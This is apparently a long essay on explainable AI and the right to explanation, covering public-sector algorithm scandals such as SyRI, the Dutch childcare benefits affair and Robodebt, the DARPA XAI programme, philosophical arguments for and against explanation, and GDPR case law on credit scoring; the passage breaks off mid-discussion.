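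The Houston school district settled the teachers' union's lawsuit over value-added scores in October 2017 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). The AFT, the union's parent body, said the district promised not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge.

Secrecy was again the main problem, but the amount of data involved also made the scores hard to check. Each score depended on the results of students across the state, so even a teacher who had the complete formula would have needed all those results to check their own score. An explanation of that score would not have revealed an error in someone else's data.

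### A model the court could not see: SyRI

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "risk indication system") to look for benefit and tax fraud. The system linked up to 17 categories of data from different public bodies, including records on work, tax, housing and debts. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs. If the total reached a cut-off, an analyst reviewed the case and could issue a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating. The authorities could keep the report for two years and had no duty to tell the person about it. They used the system only in neighbourhoods they regarded as problem areas.

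Civil rights groups sued, arguing that SyRI used deep learning (neural networks with many layers). The state said it was "a simple decision tree" but refused to disclose the model or its warning signs, arguing that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court said in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that it could not tell whether the state's description was correct. The court accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI was not currently using deep learning, but noted that the law allowed it.

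The court struck down the SyRI legislation for violating the right to respect for private life. It accepted that fighting fraud could justify linking some data. But because it had no insight into the model, and no other safeguards made up for that, it could not conclude that the intrusion was proportionate. The court also objected to how much data the law allowed and to the lack of independent review beforehand. It found a risk that SyRI discriminated against poor people or immigrants, though it did not find that this had happened. Nobody outside could check whether the state had dealt with that risk.

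This was almost purely a problem of secrecy. The state disclosed so little that the court could not establish whether complexity was also a problem. The state had some reason to worry that fraudsters who knew the warning signs could avoid some of them, but that hardly justifies hiding the model from a court or an independent inspector.

### Simple rules with terrible results

The Dutch childcare benefits affair did more harm than SyRI. The tax office paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether they had qualified. For years it reclaimed the whole benefit over small faults, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all of it. The tax office also labelled many parents as fraudsters on little evidence and refused them payment plans. Some parents who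 asked for their files received pages that officials had mostly blacked out.

A learning model helped to choose whom to check by giving applications a risk score, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the staff did not know why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority had found in 2020 that the model used whether the applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also criticised parliament for passing a harsh law, and the courts for upholding the all-or-nothing reading of it until 2019. The government resigned in January 2021.

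All three kinds of opacity were present. The tax office hid files, parents could not understand how the risk score worked, and the staff who received the scores could not see the reasons for them. But the model only selected people for checks. Officials then applied the rule that ruined families, and that rule was simple enough to explain in one sentence.

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a formula, not a learned model, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly totals, so the system divided each total by 26. Suppose someone claimed benefits for 13 fortnights without earnings, then worked for 13 fortnights and earned A$26,000. The system spread these earnings evenly, at A$1,000 per fortnight, and flagged the person as having hidden income while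 on benefits. Unless people could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before, they received a debt notice.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was not valid. By then the scheme had wrongly recovered about A$750 million from some 380,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal", and that before it began, officials had received legal advice that averaging did not comply with the law. The government did not share that advice with the people it said owed money. Many of them also did not know that the system had averaged their income, and could hardly have worked it out from the letters. Secrecy and lack of knowledge both helped make the scheme opaque, even though the calculation was simple arithmetic.

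### What explanation tools could have done

Methods for explaining complex models would not have solved the problem in any of these cases. Loomis needed Northpointe's weights, Houston's teachers needed data and code, and the Dutch court needed to see a model that the state was hiding. A counterfactual explanation of a Robodebt notice might have read, "With a lower yearly income, you would owe nothing." That would have described the calculation accurately without revealing the error in it. A plain statement that the government had spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights would have been much more useful and would have required no research.

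Such tools might still have helped a little. Northpointe could have published how much each attribute contributed to Loomis's score without releasing the whole formula, if it had agreed to do so. Complexity mattered most in the selection of parents for checks, where a feature attribution could have shown staff or auditors that nationality was raising the scores. However, the tax office had chosen to give the model that attribute, so a list of inputs would have alerted them sooner and with less work.

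These five cases are a biased sample, though. Outsiders noticed the Robodebt error because it was easy to understand once somebody looked. A model that harmed people through an obscure combination of hundreds of attributes might never produce a scandal, because nobody could say what had gone wrong. The cases support putting disclosure and lawful rules first, but they don't show that complexity is harmless.

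### From expert systems to DARPA

Researchers had started working on explanation long before these disputes, mostly for other reasons. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, ran on several hundred hand-written rules. When MYCIN requested information, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion. These explanations were faithful because they showed the steps the program had actually taken.

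MYCIN also shows why researchers later turned to justifications. One of its rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. William Clancey, who worked on the project, pointed out in 1983 that the program could display this rule but not justify it, because nobody had included the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by Michael van Lent and colleagues, who had built a military training game in which players could question computer-controlled soldiers about their actions. By then machine learning was gradually replacing hand-written rules. It gave better results but left no readable steps to display, so researchers had to find ways to produce explanations, which had taken little extra work with rule-based programs.

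The US military's research agency, DARPA, made this a large field. It planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015, before the Loomis ruling, and funded it from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes the aim as creating systems that end users could understand and appropriately trust. Appropriate trust means that a user should also learn when not to trust the system. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions a user should be able to answer, including "Why not something else?" and "How do I correct an error?"

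DARPA had in mind users such as an intelligence analyst deciding which activity to investigate, or an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission. These users did not include someone in Loomis's position, who wants to know whether a score is wrong and how to get it changed.

DARPA assumed that the most accurate models were usually the hardest to explain, and funded three approaches to this problem. Some of its 11 development teams worked on models that people could read. Others modified neural networks so that they produced explanations along with their outputs. The third approach was to treat the model as a black box and fit a simpler model to its behaviour, as LIME does. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation.

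In their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the programme's managers and its evaluator no longer thought that explanation had to reduce accuracy, since training a model to explain itself could sometimes improve it. Slides from July 2021 by Matt Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, give an example. One team used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier was using the right parts of a picture, and its accuracy at identifying bird species rose from 82.3% to 85.0%. This is a modest gain on one kind of task, and the retrospective accepts that researchers still need to work out when such gains occur.

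DARPA had wanted a computational model of how people understand explanations, but this proved too ambitious, and the psychologists produced descriptive accounts instead. It had planned to test the teams on common problems but later let them choose their own, which makes their results harder to compare. Gunning and colleagues concluded that no single method suits every user, and that researchers still lacked well-established measures of whether an explanation works.

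Turek reported that the about 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved participants' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were more useful when the system was wrong, and the effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. People's preference for explanations is therefore weak evidence that they understand the model. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, who worked on one of the teams, found in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that participants formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI system worked and often held on to them.

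## The ethical arguments for explanation and the replies to them

While DARPA's teams were building explanation tools, ethicists, companies and governments were adding explanation to their lists of principles for AI. For one influential list, published in 2018 by the European forum AI4People, Luciano Floridi and colleagues compared the 47 principles in six earlier lists. They found that most matched four principles long familiar in medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. They added a fifth, *explicability*, which covers how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. They meant it to support the other four. For instance, people need some idea of how a machine would act in their place to decide sensibly whether to let it make a decision for them.

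The European Commission's expert group on AI included explicability in its ethics guidelines the following year. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) found similar demands in statements from Microsoft, Google and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. Some of the wording left it unclear whether the principle covered all AI or only certain decisions.

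Lists like these state a demand but explain little about why it holds or how much weight it has. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) proposes treating explicability as a prima facie duty, meaning one that stronger duties can override. How easily they override it depends on the arguments for explicability, of which three are especially common.

### Planning a life and speaking up

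In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) develops one of these arguments in detail. The paper starts with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose hero is executed without ever learning what crime he is supposed to have committed. He could not have avoided punishment by obeying the rules, because he didn't know them, and he could not show that the court had made a mistake. Vredenburgh sees a milder version of this in Washington, D.C., where teachers lost their jobs partly because of a complex, proprietary scoring model that nobody could explain to them.

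1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within any institution that has power over their prospects and that they cannot realistically avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it, and no alternative protects it as well.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. If a protection is necessary for a weighty interest under threat, and its cost is tolerable, people have a right to it.
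6. So people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

*Informed self-advocacy* is Vredenburgh's term for three abilities: having a say in what the rules are, planning one's life around them, and getting mistakes corrected. Premise 1 covers lenders but not chess clubs because, although nobody has to borrow, few people can do without credit. Huang and Grote mention several recent critics who think self-advocacy is too narrow a basis for the right and want to replace it with a more fundamental value or add others, such as democratic legitimacy. These critics mostly accept that people have the right but disagree about why.

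Premise 3, that nothing else works as well as explanation, is easier to attack. Kyle Behm applied for a string of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. Nobody explained why, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. So evidence of wrongdoing can seemingly be enough without an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. Most people told that they had scored "red" would not know what the test measured or why an employer thought it mattered, so they could not tell whether they had grounds for complaint. To challenge a rule or its application, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it.

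Vredenburgh thinks that to plan, people need information about what generally causes the outcome the institution cares about. A refused borrower would learn what tends to make people repay loans, and which of those things the lender considers. Telling the applicant that an income of 40 would have brought the score to 420 instead gives them a fact about the model. Vredenburgh's version discourages people from trying to improve a proxy that has nothing to do with repayment. But it is riskier for the applicant, who might become a much safer borrower and still score 380 if the model gives no weight to what changed.

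Another possible substitute is information about the system as a whole, such as its purpose, error rates, known biases and how well human oversight works. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) grants that people could use this information to oppose a system that works against their interests. But it would not help them much with a mistake in their own case, since a system can be acceptable overall and still get one application wrong. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor doubts that automated systems can provide the kind of explanation people want, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

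Premise 4, on cost, raises a dilemma that Vredenburgh discusses. A short, general account of a complicated model is cheap to produce but may leave out what the person needs to know. A detailed account fitted to each person would be more useful, but expensive to produce and hard to understand. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules, together with free experts who can help people use it. Caseworkers used to do this job in Indiana's welfare system. After the state automated the process, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask which form or signature was missing.

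Vredenburgh also argues that explanations of algorithms cost little because computer scientists have built tools to generate them. That now looks optimistic, since Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) conclude in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the standard tools give people only weak grounds for overturning a decision. This criticism applies less to the proposal for free experts, who can look for patterns across many cases, but that proposal would need funding.

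Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg make the most direct recent challenge to a general right to explanation. MINT's *No right to an explanation* (2025), a research group's summary of their paper, reports their view that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Huang and Grote count them among critics who object that the right would require more openness than people expect from service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice. Part of Vredenburgh's argument already allows for this objection by limiting the right. There is no right to explanation when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, it may not use a procedure so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply. When it distributes benefits, such as jobs, a more abstract explanation is enough, provided that no applicant is better placed than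 the others to use it. Karlan and Kugelberg's objection therefore has less force against this limited right than against a general one.

### Answering a judgment

Suppose the lender was right to refuse the applicant, who doesn't want to apply again. An explanation would do little to help the applicant plan, but many people would still think the lender owes one because it has judged someone. This idea underlies the legal requirements of due process, and it can serve as a separate argument for explanation.

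1. An institution that imposes a serious burden on someone by judging their case must let them answer the judgment.
2. Nobody can answer a judgment without knowing its grounds.
3. If the institution relies on an opaque model, the person cannot learn the grounds.
4. So institutions must not rely on opaque models when they impose serious burdens by judging people.

Someone who cares only about results would reject premise 1. John Rawls described criminal trials as a case of imperfect procedural justice, because they are a fallible way to reach the correct result of convicting the guilty and freeing the innocent. If only results matter, a hearing is valuable only to the extent that it prevents errors. Buijsman contrasts this view with the work of Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who hold that defendants should have the chance to speak and present evidence even when the court would reach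 the right result anyway, because denying them that chance treats them as objects to be sorted.

Binns (2017) adds that accountable decision-makers should justify their systems' outputs by appeal to public reason, roughly the principles that citizens with different values could all accept. This demand for justification raises a doubt about premise 2. If there are good reasons for a decision, perhaps the person doesn't need to know how the model arrived at it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

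Their view applies better to the model's general use than to a single decision. An applicant can change a decision only by challenging what produced it, so refuting a reason that played no part in the score would leave the score at 380.

Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, raise a different objection to premise 2. People already accept human judgments whose grounds are hidden. Juries in many countries convict without giving reasons. Judges and managers do give reasons, but these are not always the ones they acted on, and they may not know the difference themselves. Zerilli and colleagues therefore suspect that critics apply a double standard by holding algorithms to a level of transparency that human decision-makers have never reached.

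This is largely true of people, but it's less clear what follows from it. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the reasoning as a step from "opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders" to "the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken". Hill replies that people and opaque AI are opaque in very different ways, and that the concern was never about the amount of transparency. We have a lifetime's practice dealing with human opacity. We know that judges get tired and that managers favour their friends, and institutions have built safeguards against such weaknesses. A jury may not explain its verdict, but the defendant still knows the charge, has heard all the evidence and can appeal. Stated reasons are also useful even if they are partly invented afterwards, because a judge who gives a reason in one case comes under pressure to apply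 it in the next.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh accept that there is a double standard and defend it for some situations. Zerilli and colleagues think it is usually enough to explain an algorithm the way we explain a person, by its goals and the information it had. Günther and Kasirzadeh answer that this fails when a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail. If a faulty component makes an automated car crash, nobody can understand the crash without knowing how the car is built. They also mention, but don't develop, the point that people have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection, while machines don't. Both points seem right, but they support a higher standard for explanations given to investigators and engineers more than for those given to the person who receives the judgment.

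Robbins thinks principles of explicability go wrong at premise 3, which moves from an opaque model to an opaque decision. He argues that the duty to explain applies to decisions, not to whatever makes them. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts dancing, and it would be absurd to require that children in general be explicable. Similarly, Robbins sees no need for explanations from a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The system detected cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds sooner. If it misses a case, the operator is no worse off than without it, unless operators come to rely on it.

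Robbins holds that refusing a loan does require an explanation, and that this is a good reason not to leave the refusal to an opaque model. Buijsman applies this idea to the design of procedures. He describes a health insurer that lets a model approve claims with high scores and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. Anyone whose claim is rejected can then get the reasons from the employee who rejected it. In another example, a system suggests what to test for next when a patient may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results, so neither doctor nor patient needs to know how the model chose the tests.

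This answers premise 3 well when the opaque step does no harm of its own. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a model also only selected applications and people made the decisions, but the selection itself did harm by exposing parents to harsh treatment. Buijsman's design also requires people to decide independently of the model. The insurer's employees may guess that a claim reached them because a model doubted it, and an organisation under pressure to save money may not manage to keep their decisions independent.

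### Finding faults and holding someone responsible

The remaining argument doesn't depend on anything owed to the person judged. It concerns everyone who has an interest in systems working properly.

1. People must be able to find errors and discrimination in any system that makes or shapes important decisions, and someone must answer for them.
2. Nobody can find these faults without seeing how the outputs arise.
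3. Nobody can properly answer for a fault if its source is unknown.
4. So any system that makes or shapes important decisions must be explainable.

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects premise 2 for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium they are still unsure why it stabilises mood. Confident explanations have sometimes done more harm than ignorance. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. London concludes that when doctors know little about causes, careful testing protects patients better than explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice" if their lower accuracy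 means that they miss more disease.

London argues that a system, like a drug, should be approved only for particular uses, and that a good score alone isn't enough reason to trust it. London also says developers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow new patients instead of relying on old records, and keep checking it afterwards.

A well-known pneumonia case shows both the strength and the weakness of this position. A neural network predicted which patients were likely to die, and rated those with asthma as safer than average. The rating was accurate because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. But using the predictions to decide who could go home would have endangered those patients. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the problem, preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.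 London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under usual care, which is what its data recorded. The mistake would be to use it for another purpose without testing it for that purpose.

This is a fair diagnosis, but somebody first has to notice that there are two questions. An ordinary test on past records would not reveal the problem, because the network's predictions were correct for those records. A trial in which the network allocated care might reveal it, at some risk to the asthma patients in the trial. Reading a model is an easier and safer way to discover that it associates asthma with lower risk. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine matters when it stops people from making sure that a model will work in new settings, or stops clinicians from working well with it.

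Buijsman's reply to London focuses on clinicians working badly with a model. Even on London's terms, what matters is the quality of the final decisions, and an accurate model does not guarantee good ones. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time unaided. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they were right only 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with it. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of AI. Those whose tool was 85% accurate did worse than those whose tool was 75% accurate, apparently because they paid less attention.

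These results show that accuracy is not enough, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman reports that in most experiments, feature attributions and counterfactual explanations have made little or no difference to such decisions. He suspects this is because the explanations failed to make the systems understandable, and points to a few studies in which explanations designed to make an answer easier to check improved results. If he is right, the practical case for explanation depends partly on explanations better than the usual ones.

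The philosopher Maya Krishnan disputes premise 2 more generally. In a 2020 paper she argues that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, which they can reach by other means. To be justified in believing an output, they only need the model to be reliable. To prevent discrimination, they can compare the model's results for different groups and correct any disparity. To combine its output with human judgment, they only need to know which attributes it considered.

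ProPublica's work on COMPAS supports Krishnan on discrimination, since its reporters found a disparity without seeing the formula. But comparing groups reveals only the disparities someone has thought to check for. If the loan rule did penalise surnames beginning with K, the lender might check its approval rates by sex, age and ethnicity, find nothing wrong, and keep refusing people because of their surnames. Anyone who could read the rule would see the fault at once. Krishnan's methods are often better for measuring a suspected harm, but they are worse at finding harms no one suspects.

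Premise 3 is too strong, because blame doesn't always require an explanation. The law can make a manufacturer pay for brakes that failed for unknown reasons, and a hospital can be responsible for choosing a model and for testing it badly. Without an explanation, though, it is harder to prevent the same fault from happening again. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, people could guess the cause from the colour and shape, but subtler mistakes have no such clues. Buijsman concedes that even a developer who knows the cause may have few ways to fix it beyond retraining the model on different data.

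### Can interpretable models take the place of opaque ones?

Robbins calls his second objection a catch-22. An explanation helps someone check a decision only if that person already knows which considerations are acceptable. But anyone who knows that, he argues, can write those considerations into an ordinary program and has no need for machine learning.

People can learn more from data than this implies without giving up control. A lender may know that income, time in the job and missed payments are acceptable considerations but not know whether a missed payment should lower an applicant's score by 20 points or 60. Training can determine the number, as it did for the loan rule, and people can then read the result and object to it.

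Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should generally build interpretable models for such decisions from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A post hoc explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, the other 10% receive a wrong account of their own case and have no way of knowing it is wrong.

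The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data in the form of a table with meaningful attributes. Her best-known example is a model for predicting rearrest within two years, which a computer learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest in three situations:

- the person is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences;
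- the person has more than three earlier offences.

It predicts no arrest for anyone else. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than a hundred pieces of information. She expects such results more generally because, when many different models perform almost equally well on a data set, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This reasoning makes her claim plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a good simple model exists for a given problem, or that anyone can find it.

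Other evidence is more mixed. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear tendency for accuracy to fall as explainability rises. The management scholar Theodoros Evgeniou told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that opaque models were by far the most accurate in medical imaging. He said the difference tended to be small on simpler data sets, but that opaque models did much better on some data sets. A short formula can do little with pixels because a single pixel, unlike an income or a missed payment, means nothing by itself. Rudin answers that even image models can be partly readable. She has helped to build networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, and that show users the comparison. People can follow that comparison, but not how the network decides that two patches look alike.

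Small differences in accuracy can matter too. For a lender that handles 100,000 applications a year, one percentage point is 1,000 decisions. Rudin's policy proposal takes account of this, since it would bar opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make anyone selling an opaque model report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. London could accept either version, because he objects to sacrificing accuracy, not to interpretable models themselves. The evidence supports putting the burden of proof on whoever wants the opaque model in credit and criminal justice, where the data usually come as tables, but not for scans.

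### The surgeon and the judge

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between an AI surgeon that cured 90% of its patients but could not explain how it worked, and a human surgeon who cured 80%. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

Most people would presumably say no, and many would choose the AI. In a hypothetical court, 1,000 defendants stand trial, 200 of them innocent. A human judge convicts 20 of the innocent and acquits 80 of the guilty. An opaque system would convict 10 of the innocent and acquit 40 of the guilty, halving both kinds of error, but it outputs only "guilty" or "not guilty". Far fewer people would be comfortable with this system, although the improvement is at least as impressive.

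The two cases differ partly because everyone can agree on how to count a surgeon's successes. Doctors can follow the patients for five years and see who is alive, but nobody has a list of which defendants were really guilty. If the developers tested their system against past verdicts, every disagreement with a human judge would count as the system's error, so it could never appear better than the judges. In the story, the system has a lower error rate by stipulation, but a real court would have great difficulty establishing that. London's argument depends on results that people can check, so it applies much better to the surgeon than to the judge.

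Even if someone had solved this problem and the figures were beyond doubt, the three arguments would still apply differently to the cases. To plan their lives, patients need to know the chances of a cure, the risks and the alternatives, and they can learn all of this without knowing how the system works. Defendants need to know what conduct the court will punish, and reading the criminal code wouldn't tell them how the system applies it. The surgeon doesn't accuse anyone, whereas an innocent defendant has something to say in reply, perhaps that the witness confused two people, and cannot tell whether it would change the verdict. The accountability argument is weaker here because both error rates are known, but a known rate does not identify the 10 innocent people who need an appeal.

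People's different reactions to the AI surgeon and the opaque judge seem to depend on whether someone has consented, whether the decision burdens them, and whether it condemns them, rather than on the difference between medicine and law. If the surgeon could order operations on people who had refused them, most of the comfort would disappear, and patients would want to know why it had chosen them. If the judge could only acquit, and sent everyone else to an ordinary trial, it would look much less frightening, like the insurer's model that can approve claims but not reject them, although victims of crime might reasonably want to know why a defendant had gone free. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, draws a related line within medicine. It finds the case against opaque systems that act autonomously compelling,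 but not the case against all unexplainable medical AI.

The intuition about the judge is not decisive, however. The human judge sends 10 more innocent people to prison, and hearing the court's reasons probably would not console them. Reasons would seem worth more than the opaque system's advantage if it prevented only one wrongful conviction in a million trials, but insisting on them would begin to look cruel if it prevented nearly all wrongful convictions. The argument from respect explains why reasons have a value beyond the errors they prevent, but nobody has shown how many wrongful convictions that value could outweigh.

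## Information about the logic involved: the European right to an explanation

Philosophers still disagree about whether people should have a right to explanation, and European lawyers spent much of the past decade disagreeing about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gave them one. The GDPR is the European Union's privacy law, and since May 2018 it has applied to almost every organisation that handles personal data in the EU. Unlike American credit law, it covers rejected job applications and blocked accounts as well as refused loans, but its rules on automated decisions mostly apply only to decisions made entirely by computer.

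### What the regulation provides

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

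Under Article 13, an organisation that collects data directly from people must tell them whether it makes automated decisions of this kind and, if so, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 14 places the same duty on organisations that get the data elsewhere, as credit bureaus usually do. Article 15 lets people ask for this information at any time, along with a copy of their data. The wording is almost identical in all three articles, and none of them mentions an explanation.

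The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71 of the GDPR. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the legislators' reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals don't create duties of their own. Recital 71 lists safeguards for automated decisions, including a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Article 22 lists nearly the same safeguards but leaves this one out.

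### Three readings

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, then at Oxford, wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. They were writing mainly for machine learning researchers and discussed the legal basis only briefly, relying on the GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions and its duty to give meaningful information about the logic involved. In their view, an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's input attributes relate to its predictions, for example which attributes matter most and whether belonging to a minority makes an applicant less likely to get a loan.

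Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied in 2017 that the GDPR contains no such right. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a specific decision. A lender can tell people before they apply that missed payments lower their score, but it can tell the refused applicant that a missed payment cost 60 points only after scoring the application. Wachter and her co-authors thought that the GDPR guaranteed only the general kind of explanation, for several reasons:

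- Recital 71 is not binding. The European Parliament had wanted to put the right to an explanation in a binding article, but it disappeared during negotiations, which suggests that the legislators left it out on purpose.
- Organisations owe the information in Articles 13 and 14 when they collect the data or soon afterwards, usually before there is any decision to explain.
- People can use Article 15 after a decision, but it repeats the wording of the other two and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which sounds like a description of the future.

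They were not opposed to explanations, and recommended that the legislators add the missing right.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered later that year that Articles 13 to 15 amount to a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They argued that information is "meaningful", as the law requires, if people can use it, above all to exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that general and specific explanations are separate. Most models always give the same output for the same inputs, so a complete explanation of the model also explains each decision. An applicant who knows the loan rule and the pass mark of 420 can work out the refusal on paper.

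This works for the loan rule but not for a network too large for anyone to follow. That limit doesn't weaken their main argument, because an account nobody can use would not be meaningful. Wachter and her co-authors had better evidence about what the negotiators did. But Selbst and Powles better explained what the information is for, and since European judges consider a law's purpose as well as its wording, their reading was more likely to succeed in court.

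### When a score is itself a decision

Judges had to settle who must give an explanation before deciding what it must contain. A bank refused a loan to a German woman after getting a negative score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, the bureau told her what it was and outlined its methods, but withheld the attributes and weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the banks made the decisions. The bank could hardly explain the score either, since it had received only the result.

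The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on the case in December 2023. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. Otherwise people could be left without an explanation, because the bureau could claim it had made no decision and the bank could not explain the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

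If a bureau gives an applicant a score of 380 and the bank refuses nearly everyone below 420, the bureau has made the decision and owes the applicant an account of its logic. The answer is less clear if the bank's staff read the payslips of everyone below 420 and approve a third of those applicants, because the Court did not specify how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly".

The Court also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody objects, so a credit bureau whose score counts as a decision needs one of the three exceptions. The contract exception covers contracts between the person and the organisation that decides, and most borrowers have no contract with a credit bureau. That leaves consent or a national law, and the German court doubted that Germany's law on scoring was valid.

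National authorities have since applied the ruling. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that Austria's data protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and that a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations two months later. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

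### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much a company has to explain, and the CJEU answered much of that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

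The company lost in 2019, when the Austrian court found that it had not told CK enough to understand her score. The company had sent her a score and stated that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had told CK nothing more since. When CK challenged this decision, the next court suspected that the company's information was false. The information showed her as having very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

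That court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed the personal data that went into the score, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value (for instance, a scoring rule might treat everyone between 30 and 39 alike). The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether its account was true.

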